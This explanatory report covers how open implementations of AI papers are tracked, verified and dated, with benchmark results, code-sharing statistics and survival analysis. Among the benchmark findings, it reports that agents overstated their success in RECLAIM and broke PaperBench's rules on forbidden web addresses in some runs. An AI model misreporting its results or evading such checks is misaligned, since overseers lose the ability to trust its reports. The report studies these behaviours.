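| Layer 2 | 0.000003 |
| Layer 3 | 0.41 |
| Final output | 2.7 |

Layer 3 received almost identical inputs in both versions but produced different outputs, so the mistake is in that layer. According to the guide, common causes include a missing layer, a wrong offset in the numbers that encode word order, and dropout left on. The test would also detect the reversed sign in "rotate_half" that a comparison of code tokens misses.

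Doing this by hand means adding print statements throughout two programs. Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a tool that records the values automatically. During a single run, it logs the inputs and outputs of the model's components, with their shape, average, spread, minimum and maximum. A second file holds the values themselves. The programmer makes a record for each version and looks for the first place where the two differ. By default the tool records only the first and last of a model's repeated layers, so checking every layer requires changing a setting. It works only with PyTorch, and it can miss calculations done in separate high-speed code.

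Other companies use the same approach with different pass marks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has instructions for porting models that turn a text into a single vector. A port passes if the cosine similarity between its vectors and the reference's is above 0.999. That is a sensible measure for a search engine, but it doesn't depend on the vectors' length, so a port whose vectors were exactly double the reference's would get a perfect score.

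The test needs a reference implementation, and usually weights as well. If the only available weights belong to a very large model, Hugging Face suggests building a small version with random weights and copying those into the port, but this still requires the original code. Someone who rebuilds a model from a paper with no released code has nothing to compare against. Wang was in this position with AlphaGenome until DeepMind released its code.

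For the same reason, the test compares one implementation with another and doesn't check either against the paper. A perfect port of the image model above would include the hidden sigmoid and pass with no differences.

It also checks only inference, not training. Hugging Face's tool turns off the calculation of gradients, which are used to adjust a model's weights during training. The reversed penalty and the missing updates in federated learning affect only training, so two versions that differed in these ways would still give identical outputs once they had the same weights. A programmer with both sets of training code could find the reversed penalty by comparing the loss and gradients for one batch of data, but would have to compare a whole round of training to find the missing updates.

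Outputs that match on one input may differ on others. For example, a short sentence won't reveal a mistake in a sliding attention window, so a careful tester also tries long and unusual inputs.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Once a tracker has found a difference, someone has to decide which version is the real model. A famous example concerns the Transformer. Each of its blocks adds the output of a calculation to its own input x, and it also normalises the numbers. A question on the forum AI Stack Exchange, *where should we place layer normalization in a transformer model*, sets the paper's formula beside official code from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. The two put the steps in a different order:

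paper: LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

code: x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x))

The two orders behave differently in training but need almost the same weights, so counting weights would hardly tell them apart. In *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*, Raschka points out that the updated official code normalises first by default, and cites later research suggesting that this works better. A reader replied with a link to a version of the official code that seems to normalise last, as in the paper, so the order may depend on the date of the code.

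One argument for treating the paper as the definition of a model is that reviewers read it and other researchers cite it, while a repository can change every week. When the two disagree, the mistake may also be in the code. Xu and colleagues found a project whose paper describes a loss with two terms, while the code had only one. When asked, the authors confirmed that they had uploaded an old version by accident.

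On the other hand, the published results came from running some version of the code. Weights also work properly only with the calculation that produced them. If a programmer loaded the image model's weights into a version without the sigmoid, the outputs would be wrong, even if that version matched the paper exactly.

In practice, a third source often becomes the reference. Hugging Face wants its Transformers library to be the "source of truth" for model definitions, and others already treat it that way. *Layer comparison*, a guide from Modular, which makes software for running models, tells programmers to compare their version of a model with a trusted reference, typically the one in Transformers. This is convenient, but a mistake in the library would pass into every port tested against it.

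The code that trained a particular set of weights should be the authority on those weights, because it is the only version known to work with them. The paper is the better authority on the idea, since other people read, cite and build from it. A tracker can use either one depending on the purpose, but it needs to record which versions of the paper and code it compared. Baumgärtner and Gurevych saved the version of the code, and where possible of the paper, from the time of the complaint for each of their real cases.

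### A scale of fidelity

A yes-or-no field for "implements the paper" would give the same answer for an unfinished sketch and an exact port. A tracker could instead record one of five levels for each link:

| Level | What the tracker has established |
|---|---|
| 0. Mention | The repository cites the paper but doesn't implement its model |
| 1. Partial implementation | Some of the model's components are in the code, and others are missing or unfinished |
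| 2. Full architecture | The code has every component that the paper describes, and a checker has listed any differences |
| 3. Matching outputs | With the same weights and inputs, the code gives the same values as a reference version, within a stated tolerance |
| 4. Matching results | Somebody has trained the model with this code, and it does as well as the paper reports on the same tests |

Dude's four labels would work well for level 2. The tracker could mark each component as matched, partial, mismatch or unfound, and record whether a person or a language model checked it. Since language models still miss some discrepancies, the tracker should never report "no discrepancies found" as "no discrepancies".

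A project can reach level 4 without passing level 3. A team without the original weights can't compare outputs, but it can train its own model and test it. A port that uses the original weights can reach level 3 without any training code. It is therefore best to date each level separately and leave untested levels blank.

For AlphaGenome, Wang's rewrite would be listed at level 1 once its repository contained real code. The genomicsxai port would reach level 3 by 10 March 2026. Level 4 would be blank for both because they used DeepMind's weights.

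## Reimplementing a model from the paper alone

If nobody has released a model's code, anyone who wants it has to reimplement the model from the paper, as Wang began to do with AlphaGenome. This used to take a skilled programmer at least several days. An AI agent can now attempt it for about the price of lunch, so trackers will have many more implementations to record, and each one will be less impressive.

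### What the paper has to include

Someone reimplementing a model from its paper alone needs a full description of the architecture, including every layer, its size, its inputs, and the small operations between layers, such as normalisation. That is enough to write code that runs. Reproducing the paper's results also requires the loss that training minimises, the data and how the researchers prepared it, and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate).

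Someone rebuilding a model from its paper also needs to know exactly which result to aim for. Salunkhe and colleagues set one target for each of the 100 papers in their benchmark, RECLAIM. For a paper on adapting image models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, using a particular version of the model CLIP and 16 training examples per class. Without those details, nobody could tell whether a rebuilt model scored 75% because the reimplementation had failed or because the test was harder.

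Papers often leave out details needed to rebuild a model. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, recalled four common reasons for failing to rebuild a method: ambiguous notation or wording, a missing step, a loss function given without its gradient, and an unstated setting that turned out to matter a lot. Libraries such as PyTorch now calculate gradients automatically, so a missing gradient matters less than it did.

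*Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) traced many of the errors in AI-written code to data preparation, where papers tend to skip details about file formats and loading. Researchers are also vague about hardware. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each of their 100 experiments would take, but could get the figure directly from the paper for only 20.

A reader who finds no learning rate in a paper knows to guess one or ask. Other omissions can't be noticed from the paper alone. For example, nothing in the paper on the image model with the hidden sigmoid would have led a reader to look for one.

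### Raff's 255 papers

Raff's study is probably still the best guide to how often a person succeeds. Raff, a machine learning researcher, tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at their authors' code. A paper generally counted as reproduced if Raff's code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Raff made allowances for large speed improvements, so a method that ran 300 times faster could pass even if the paper reported 700. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

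Raff also wrote to authors with questions about 50 of the papers. At least one author replied for 26 of them, and Raff reproduced 22 of those (85%). Raff reproduced one of the 24 papers for which nobody replied.

The replies may not explain all of that gap. Raff suggests that getting an answer may also have been motivating, and authors whose method worked well may have been more willing to discuss it. The 50 papers also seem to have been harder than the 205 whose authors Raff never contacted, presumably because Raff tended to write to authors when stuck. The success rate was 46% for the 50 and 68% for the 205.

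Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten had a statistically significant relationship with successful reproduction. The strongest was readability, which Raff measured by the number of readings it took to write a complete implementation. Raff reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. This measure is a little circular, since people reread a paper when its method is hard to implement, and the number of readings is known only after the work is done.

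Some of the other features are easier to check in advance. Papers that gave their hyperparameters were reimplemented successfully more often, as were those with more tables. Mainly theoretical papers and those with more equations per page did worse. Papers with detailed pseudocode, or none at all, did better than those with a terse list of steps whose details were elsewhere. Neither the release of the authors' code nor the year of publication made a significant difference.

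Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, despite having access to one. Raff had more success than average with papers that needed an ordinary graphics card (GPU), perhaps because PyTorch and similar libraries make a single GPU easy to use.

The 63.5% covers only papers that Raff chose while writing a machine learning library called JSAT, because their methods would be useful in it or were personally interesting. Some of the methods were famous algorithms that others had already reproduced many times and explained in lecture notes. Raff also classed any program over 1,500 lines as highly difficult, so the study is a poor guide to how often a stranger could rebuild a large modern model.

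Some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with more time. The longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. Raff thought that survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for something to happen, would suit such data better than recording only whether each attempt succeeded.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets AI agents a similar task. The OpenAI researchers chose 20 papers that had won prominent slots at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. An agent gets a paper and has to write all the code for the paper's experiments, plus a script that runs them. The testers then copy the code to a fresh computer with one GPU and run the script, so that an agent can't just type in the paper's numbers.

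Agents may search the web but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues scanned the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

The agents don't quite work from the paper alone, though. For each paper, the researchers added a document of clarifications from its authors. These were apparently needed even though reviewers had singled out the papers for praise.

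To grade the results, the researchers and one author of each paper divided its contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, arranged as a tree. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements that a submission either passes or fails. Some concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether its results match the paper's. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it. An invented paper with two experiments might have these weights and scores:

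| Experiment | Weight in the total | Code correct (weight 1) | Code ran (weight 1) | Results match (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| Follow-up experiment | 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 25% |

This submission scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 4, or about 44%, without reproducing any results, so a PaperBench score is not the share of papers that an agent reproduced.

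Grading one submission can take an expert tens of hours, so a language model does it for about $66. The model's grades had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human grades on a set of submissions.

In the first tests, in early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and no other model reached 10%. Most of the models often stopped early because they treated the task as finished or met a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%.

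Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The humans were allowed to use AI assistants, so their score doesn't measure unaided human performance.

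Those model scores are now badly out of date. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published much higher ones with its Qwen3.8-Max model in August 2026:

| Model | Year | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2025 | 13.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 93.0% |

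The best models now score more than twice what the PhDs did, although the human figure covers only three papers. There may be little room left to improve. Starace and colleagues didn't expect even the authors' own code to get full marks, because they had found that it was often incomplete or had bugs.

Part of the rise may come from models memorizing the authors' code. That code is online for almost all of the 20 papers, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might learn it in training. An agent that remembers the code can do well without working anything out from the paper, and checking its logs for visits to forbidden websites wouldn't reveal this.

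RECLAIM's hardest papers reduce that problem because their authors released no code. The best agent tested reproduced 5 of those 33 papers, or 15%. But Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and they counted a paper as reproduced only if the agent's own experiment came close enough to the target number. A top agent can probably fully reproduce well over 15% but well under 93% of new AI papers that have no released code.

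Even the newest models can score much higher when partial credit counts than when only full reproductions do. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, where agents often have to operate specialised simulation software. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59%, but it passed the 90% mark for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. No agent passed that mark on 71 of the tasks.

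### How Paper2Code writes a repository

Attempts to automate this work predate today's language models. In *DLPaper2Code*, Sethi, Sankaran and colleagues (2017) converted the architecture diagrams and tables in 5,000 papers into code, but they could measure accuracy only on diagrams they had generated themselves. PaperCoder, a system by Seo and colleagues, gives the whole paper to a series of language model agents that work in three stages.

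The first stage is planning. An agent lists what the paper requires, including the model's parts, the loss, the data preparation and the tests. It then decides which files to write and how they fit together, and orders them so that each file comes after those it depends on. Finally, it puts the hyperparameters in a configuration file, so a researcher can change them without editing the code.

In the analysis stage, an agent goes through the planned files one at a time and notes what each must do, its inputs and outputs, and any constraints from the paper. In the coding stage, an agent writes the files in the planned order. It has the paper, the plan, the notes and all the files written so far, which should stop it from calling a function that doesn't exist.

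The order of the files mattered. Seo and colleagues added the steps one by one and had a language model score the resulting code out of 5 against the authors' code. Choosing the files without ordering them lowered the score from 3.40 to 3.13. Adding the order raised it to 3.60, and all the steps together brought it to 3.72.

The full test used 90 papers from three leading conferences in 2024. These were fairly favourable cases, because the researchers kept only papers with relatively small repositories and then chose those whose code GPT-4o rated highest. PaperCoder's average score for each conference was between 3.68 and 3.83 when the judge could see the authors' code, and at least 4.73 when the judge had only the paper. The authors' own code scored slightly higher with the paper-only judge, at least 4.80.

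The second result is less impressive than it looks. The authors' repositories were more than twice as long on average, and a judge given only the paper can't mark code down for omitting something the paper doesn't mention. A tracker that checks code against the paper alone has the same problem.

Seo and colleagues also asked papers' first authors to compare several AI-written versions of their code. PaperCoder's version came first in 22 of 25 comparisons, and 92% of the judges thought it would make reproducing the work easier than starting from scratch. It included about 80% of the parts of the method that they considered essential. Such a version is very useful to a researcher with no code, but a tracker should still list it as a partial implementation because it lacks about a fifth of those parts.

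### Writing, reproducing and training

Agents have made some parts of this work much easier than others, and writing out an architecture is probably now the easiest. When Seo and colleagues ran five of PaperCoder's repositories by hand, they had to change an average of 0.81% of the lines to get them working. Most of the changes were small, such as replacing an outdated command.

Code that runs may still give the wrong results. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades the code without running it, and PaperCoder scored 45% or 51% on it, depending on the underlying model. It scored 28% on ten of the papers when execution and results were also graded. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48 (1 would be perfect agreement), so a high score for the code alone was a weak guide to whether the experiment would work.

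Reproducing a small experiment is harder, and it depends a great deal on what the authors released. RECLAIM sorts its papers accordingly:

| What the authors released | What the agent must do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the model | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run it | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 5 of 33 (15%) |

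The groups are small, so the gap between the first two rows could be chance. Stronger models have done much better at rerunning released code. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which tests this, the top score was 21% in 2024. A late-2025 model reached 78%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

RECLAIM's attempts cost an average of $12.21 each, but most failed, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66. That is still much cheaper than several days of an expert's time.

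The agents' most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of 400 runs, 38 of them on papers without code. In successful runs where the agent had to rebuild a method, it tested the new part against a number in the paper before using much computing time. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) presents a workflow built around this kind of checking, which requires the agent to list the claims it will test and record the evidence for each one.

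These benchmarks hardly test the training of large models. On PaperBench, each submission runs on a single GPU. Starace and colleagues allowed the final scripts 12 hours, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes. RECLAIM uses the cheapest experiment that supports each paper's main claim and allows at most 96 hours on one Nvidia H100. The full 96 hours would cost $192 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed.

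Even with the largest allowance, agents succeeded in only 1 of 48 attempts. They used just 6.2% of their computing time in those attempts, so a shortage of chips didn't cause the failures. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that experiments that need more computing are also more complicated.

For bigger models, the chips become the main cost. A training run that needs a million H100-hours would cost $2 million at the same hourly price, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

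So agents will probably shorten implementation delay much more than equivalence delay. That will widen the gap between the two and make code that appears the day after a paper even weaker evidence that outsiders have the capability.

### What cheap code does to tracking

In summer 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, ran a public challenge to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML conference, since many papers come without code. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face instructed participants' coding agents to help with this work. The organisers offered free GPU time and welcomed several attempts at the same paper.

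Abid reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that in 19 days, 1,221 people and their agents produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, or about three per paper. An automated judge counted 266 of the papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

Some of the logbooks have very little to do with the paper they name. One names a paper on recommending AI agents to users, but its experiment gives five maths problems to an existing Claude model. The same participant posted a similar logbook for a paper on running language models over long texts, with ten maths problems. Both are labelled as toy-scale, with no verified claims. Hugging Face allowed small stand-in experiments only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and required people to label them. But a program that collects paper identifiers would miss the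 labels and record two implementations.

A logbook can also be useful without implementing anything. *Falsification logbook* checks the arithmetic in a paper on relational reasoning and finds that a reported 45% drop should be about 35%. The check took a few seconds and didn't run a model. The logbook belongs in a record of problems with the paper, and a record of implementations should list it as a mention.

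An agent's report of its own success isn't a reliable basis for sorting these repositories. In RECLAIM, agents reported 128 successes, but a separate model that checked their work confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and had 10 confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, listing 19 successes when 27 of its attempts had succeeded. If an agent writes the README, a tracker should look for saved outputs before relying on its claims.

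Several implementations of the same paper may be less independent than they look. If five people give a paper to the same language model, it will probably fill the gaps in similar ways and may repeat the same mistakes. An agent may also find the official code online or reproduce it from its training data, and outside a benchmark nobody is checking its logs. Five such repositories are much weaker evidence that the paper is complete than five written by programmers working separately.

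Comparing code can help find these near-copies, but faithful implementations should have much the same architecture anyway. Shared mistakes and arbitrary choices, such as the same odd default setting, are better signs of a common origin.

Repository dates are also less informative than they used to be. Months of changes were once a fairly good sign that someone had spent months on the work, and a repository that appeared within days of a paper usually meant that a skilled person cared about it. An agent can now produce a whole repository in hours, even for a paper that nobody plans to use. If the average implementation delay fell sharply after 2025, the reason might only be that people had used agents to implement more papers.

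Nobody seems to have measured how much of the research code on GitHub was written by agents. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin's catalogue covers research agents and related tools, not the code those agents write. Measuring it would be difficult because people can upload an agent's code under their own names without mentioning the agent.

A tracker can at least record any agent that the repository names. It also has more reason than before to record a separate date for each level of fidelity, because agents can make the first repository appear almost as early as someone wants, but a person or an agent still has to run the experiment and get matching results.

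## How many papers reach open code, and after how long

At five leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2025, slightly under half of the papers had official code that an outsider could download. Any code written by agents adds to what researchers release themselves. How long code takes to appear is much less certain, because few studies have measured it and the simplest average leaves out papers whose code has not yet been released.

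### Official code at five conferences

The largest recent count comes from Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, who examined 55,377 papers. CVPR and ICCV are conferences on computer vision, while ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning more broadly. The count worked like this:

1. A program downloaded each paper and its supplement and extracted every web address with a regular expression.
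2. A small language model, InternLM3-8B, read each address with the text around it and chose the one most likely to lead to the paper's own code.
3. A program tried to download the repository. If the address led to a project page, the program looked there for a link to the code.
4. The language model read the files and recorded whether the repository had training code, code for testing or running the model, and trained weights. It had to quote evidence for each answer.

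Adding up the results for all five conferences gives these totals:

| What the search found | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An address that the model took for the paper's code | 42,181 | 76% |
| A repository that the program could download | 31,186 | 56% |
| Training or test code in the repository | 25,376 | 46% |
| Training code | 23,046 | 42% |
| Trained weights | 11,656 | 21% |

The share of papers "with code" could be from 42% to 76%, depending on at which stage a tracker stops checking. The 46% figure is the most useful because it excludes dead links and repositories that contain only a README. About one paper in five came with weights, although some papers, such as theoretical ones, have none to release.

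Hicsonmez and colleagues rewrote their instructions to the model until its answers matched a person's on 100 papers. They wrote and checked the instructions on the same 100 papers, so this wasn't an independent test. They say the remaining errors make their estimate of how much code exists slightly too high. The model also didn't check whether the code did what the paper described.

The count also leaves out independent implementations, because the model looked for at most one repository per paper, and only for addresses given in the paper. It covers only conference papers, but companies often announce their most capable models in blog posts and technical reports instead, so the 46% is weak evidence about those models.

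### Is code sharing in decline?

Hicsonmez and colleagues report "a marked decline" in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences. Their own tables support this only in part. Dividing the number of papers with training or test code by the number of papers that they downloaded gives these shares:

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39.1% | 47.5% | 45.9% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
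| ICCV (every other year) | 42.2% | | 48.0% | | 41.0% |
| ICLR | 47.7% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| ICML | 31.3% | 40.1% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| NeurIPS | 38.4% | 38.2% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |

The share of papers that reach open code fell at both computer vision conferences, by seven percentage points at ICCV between 2023 and 2025 and by more than three at CVPR since 2022. In 2025 it didn't change at ICLR and rose very slightly at ICML. ICLR shows a fall of about one point if the total includes all accepted papers, but 119 of its 2025 papers were never downloaded, so nobody checked them for code.

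The evidence for a decline is stronger for training code alone. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with training code fell at all three conferences, from 43% to 39% at CVPR, from 49% to 47% at ICLR and from 41% to 39% at ICML. The share with test code, which lets others run the models, held steady or rose at ICLR and ICML.

The NeurIPS figures for 2025 are hard to trust. The language model found a code address in 73% of NeurIPS papers in 2023 and 96% in 2025, but the share of those addresses that failed to download rose from 21% to 41%. The number of papers with no web address fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024, probably because the published papers began to include the conference's checklist, whose standard text contains links. The model may have picked some of those links, or other wrong ones, and missed real code.

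The last step is also doubtful, because the NeurIPS 2025 counts don't fit the pattern at other conferences. The tables list 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of the two, so 1,398 papers, or 54% of the 2,608, had both. At the other four conferences that year, the figure was between 81% and 85%. The 2,608 may be a misprint for 2,208, though this is only a guess. If it is, the overlap is 81% and the share of NeurIPS papers with code is 42% instead of 49%, which makes the last step a steep fall instead of a small dip.

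Some of the decline may also come from counting too early. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected citation counts in January 2026 and probably checked the repositories around the same time. ICLR had taken place the previous April, ICCV in October and NeurIPS in December. NeurIPS researchers who had promised to release their code after the conference had therefore had only a few weeks to do so, compared with four years for those from 2021. The researchers mention that it is easy to find repositories still marked "code coming soon" a year or more later, but some of the empty repositories from late 2025 will presumably get code.

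The number of papers with training or test code at CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 5,660 in 2024 to 7,324 in 2025. Even if the share of papers with code is falling, the conferences accepted enough additional papers to raise the total. With the lower figure for NeurIPS, the 2025 total would still be 6,924.

Well-known papers are more likely than average to have code. Papers with official code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. Code may attract citations, but strong research groups may also be more cited and more willing to share code. These two explanations can't be separated using this data.

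### Why other counts differ so much

Seo and colleagues, who built PaperCoder, estimated that only 19.5% of papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 have official code. The tables from Hicsonmez and colleagues give about 49% for the same conferences and year.

The gap arises because Seo and colleagues looked for a GitHub address only in the abstracts on arXiv and the conference site OpenReview. Many researchers put the link in a footnote on the first page, at the end of the introduction or in an appendix. If the 49% is right, an abstract search finds only about two in five of the papers that have code. It is still a quick way to collect papers whose code is easy to find, but it doesn't show that the other 80.5% have no code.

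A looser search gives a much higher figure. In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023) found that the share of NeurIPS papers with code rose from 27.6% in 2016 to more than 60% from 2019 onward. They counted any paper that contained a GitHub address, so a paper that linked only to someone else's tool would count. They looked up the other papers by title on Papers with Code. For 2021, they also used an OpenReview field where researchers can list their code.

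| Count | Papers | What counted as code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 | A GitHub address in the abstract | 19.5% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | The same | A repository with training or test code | 49% |
| Zhou and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2021 | A GitHub link, a catalogue entry or a listing on OpenReview | Over 60% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | The same | An address that the model took for the paper's code | 66% |
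| Hicsonmez and colleagues | The same | A repository with training or test code | 38% |

Most of the gap between "over 60%" and 38% for NeurIPS 2021 disappears if both counts include every paper that gives a link to code, without checking what the link leads to. Figures from two studies can show a trend only if the studies counted the same thing.

Applying a single method to several years gives better evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of NeurIPS papers with code rose by 20.6 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, the year the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist and began to encourage researchers to submit code. The timing suggests that the policy worked, though code sharing was becoming more common anyway. They also found that robotics and control engineering were far behind. By 2021, about 5% of papers at the leading robotics conference and 2.6% at the leading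 control engineering conference had code, after both shares had at least tripled in five years.

Code sharing is also much less common in medicine than in AI. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* covers 3,967 articles on models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, and 12.2% of them shared code. In 2025, the share was 15.8% overall, 29.7% among articles citing a newer reporting guideline that explicitly asks about code, and 11.8% among those citing the older version. Researchers who follow the newer guideline may already have been more used to sharing code.

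### The 2010s, and links that no longer work

The best data on the previous decade come from *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which found official code for 20.5% of 36,679 papers from ten AI conferences between 2010 and 2019. The yearly share rose from about 5% to about 35%. In the newer study, the combined share for five conferences was 39% in 2021 and 49% in 2024 (without ICCV, which didn't take place that year). The methods and the conferences differ, but code sharing seems to have risen for well over a decade and then levelled off at about half of papers.

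Lin and colleagues trained a language model to recognise links to a paper's own code from the sentences around web addresses. The examples of correct links came from 13,625 records in Papers with Code. The model had an F1 of 0.909 in testing, and the researchers corrected by hand the errors they found in its final results. Papers with Code listed only about half of the papers they identified as having code. Using that catalogue alone, a tracker would have put the share of papers with code for the decade at about 10%.

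The share of papers with code also varied widely between fields. At ACL, a conference on language processing, more than half of the papers had code from 2018 onward. AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, had the lowest shares. Few of the repositories attracted much attention, and half of those on GitHub had 37 stars or fewer.

By the time Lin and colleagues checked, 8.1% of the repositories were no longer accessible. Some websites had been reorganised, some GitHub repositories had been deleted or made private, and some links worked but led to no code. Nearly a third of the researchers had put their code on their own web pages or file servers, which tend to disappear when a researcher changes jobs. If 20.5% of papers had released code and 8.1% of it was gone, about 18.8% still had code available.

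Similarly, 38 of the 447 repository links (8.5%) in the clinical articles led to private repositories, mistyped addresses or pages that weren't repositories.

In the newer conference study, 26% of the chosen addresses failed to download. Most of these failures probably weren't caused by links going dead over time, since addresses in older papers failed only slightly more often. Excluding NeurIPS, the failure rate was 27% for papers from 2021 and 24% for papers from 2025. Other causes must include things such as the language model choosing the wrong address or researchers never making the repository public.

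When a repository disappears, a tracker should keep its entry and record the dates it appeared and disappeared. Someone who wants to use the model today needs code that still exists, but someone measuring how fast the model spread needs to know whether its code was ever public, because people may have copied it before it disappeared.

### Choosing the two dates

The measured delay between a paper and its code can depend heavily on which date is used for each. AlphaGenome's official code appeared 217 days after the model was announced, and Wang's repository appeared two days after the announcement. Measured from the paper in *Nature*, the official code had no delay, and Wang's repository was 215 days early.

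Implementation delay starts when a paper first becomes public, usually as a preprint, because outsiders can begin work then. The conference date can be many months later. The date of the latest preprint version is an even worse starting point, since researchers often update a paper long after it first appears.

Publication databases also contain false dates. For *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) collected papers about the protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data that Anthropic released on 25 November 2024. They had to look up the dates of 100 records by hand because some had no month and others had 1 January, which databases often fill in when the real date is unknown. The earliest paper in their final collection is dated 30 March 2024, almost eight months before the protocol's release. One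 possible explanation is that the first version of a preprint didn't mention the protocol and a later version did. The study kept the earliest date for each paper, so it would have paired the later version's text with the first version's date.

Code is harder to date than papers. GitHub gives a creation date for every repository, but that date can be earlier or later than the code's release.

A repository's creation date is too early if the repository existed before the idea. Chidambaram and colleagues found 33,319 substantial repositories related to the protocol, and 384 of them were older than the protocol. Their owners had started them for some other purpose and added the protocol later, so the creation date can't show when they added it. The same happens when a research group adds the code for a new paper to a repository it has used for years.

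The creation date is also too early if the repository was empty or private at first. Chidambaram and colleagues filtered 148,919 repositories, removing 4,293 that were empty, 932 with no changes after the day of creation and 11,541 with no code file. So about one in nine had a creation date but nothing that a tracker could call an implementation. When researchers develop code in private and publish it with their paper, GitHub still shows the date they created the private repository, which may be months before anyone else could see it.

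The repository's creation date is too late if the researchers moved their code from another hosting site or started a clean repository for a new version.

Ideally, a tracker would measure the delay up to the date when the public could first access a version of the code that included the model. Often the repository's history and Software Heritage's copies only narrow this date to a range. If they show that the delay was between 2 and 40 days, recording it as 2 would make the programmer look much faster than the evidence supports.

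### Papers that are still waiting

Even with good dates, an average delay from paper to code can include only papers that somebody has implemented. It leaves out the papers that take longest and those that nobody ever implements.

Suppose that a tracker follows ten papers for a year. Somebody implements three of them in month 1 and two more in month 4. The tracker loses sight of another paper after month 3, perhaps because a website closed, and it had no code by then. The other four still have no code at the end of the year. The average delay for the five implemented papers is

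(1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 2.2 months

which makes implementation sound quick, although half of the papers have no known code.

Survival analysis can account for papers that have not been implemented yet. Medical researchers developed it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study or have moved away. Here, a paper "survives" until someone implements it. If observation stops before then, the paper is called censored. Its exact delay is unknown, but it is longer than the time observed, and the analysis can use that information.

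The standard estimate, called Kaplan–Meier after the two statisticians who proposed it, is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

S(t) is the estimated share of papers that still have no implementation at time t. The symbol ∏ means multiplying together one term for each time up to t when somebody implemented a paper. In each term, d is the number of papers implemented at that time, and n is the number of papers still being tracked without an implementation just before it.

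| Month | Papers at risk (n) | Implemented (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.47 |

After month 1, seven papers remain. One drops out in month 3, so six are at risk in month 4. That paper counts in full in month 1, when the tracker showed it had no code, and has no effect after it drops out. Multiplying 0.70 by 4/6 gives 0.47.

The median delay is 4 months, the first time at which S(t) is 0.5 or lower. This figure takes in all ten papers and is nearly twice the 2.2-month average for the five quickest.

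The method assumes that papers drop out of tracking for reasons unrelated to their chances of being implemented. If trackers tend to stop following obscure papers, which are also the least likely to be implemented, S(t) will be too low and implementation will look faster than it is.

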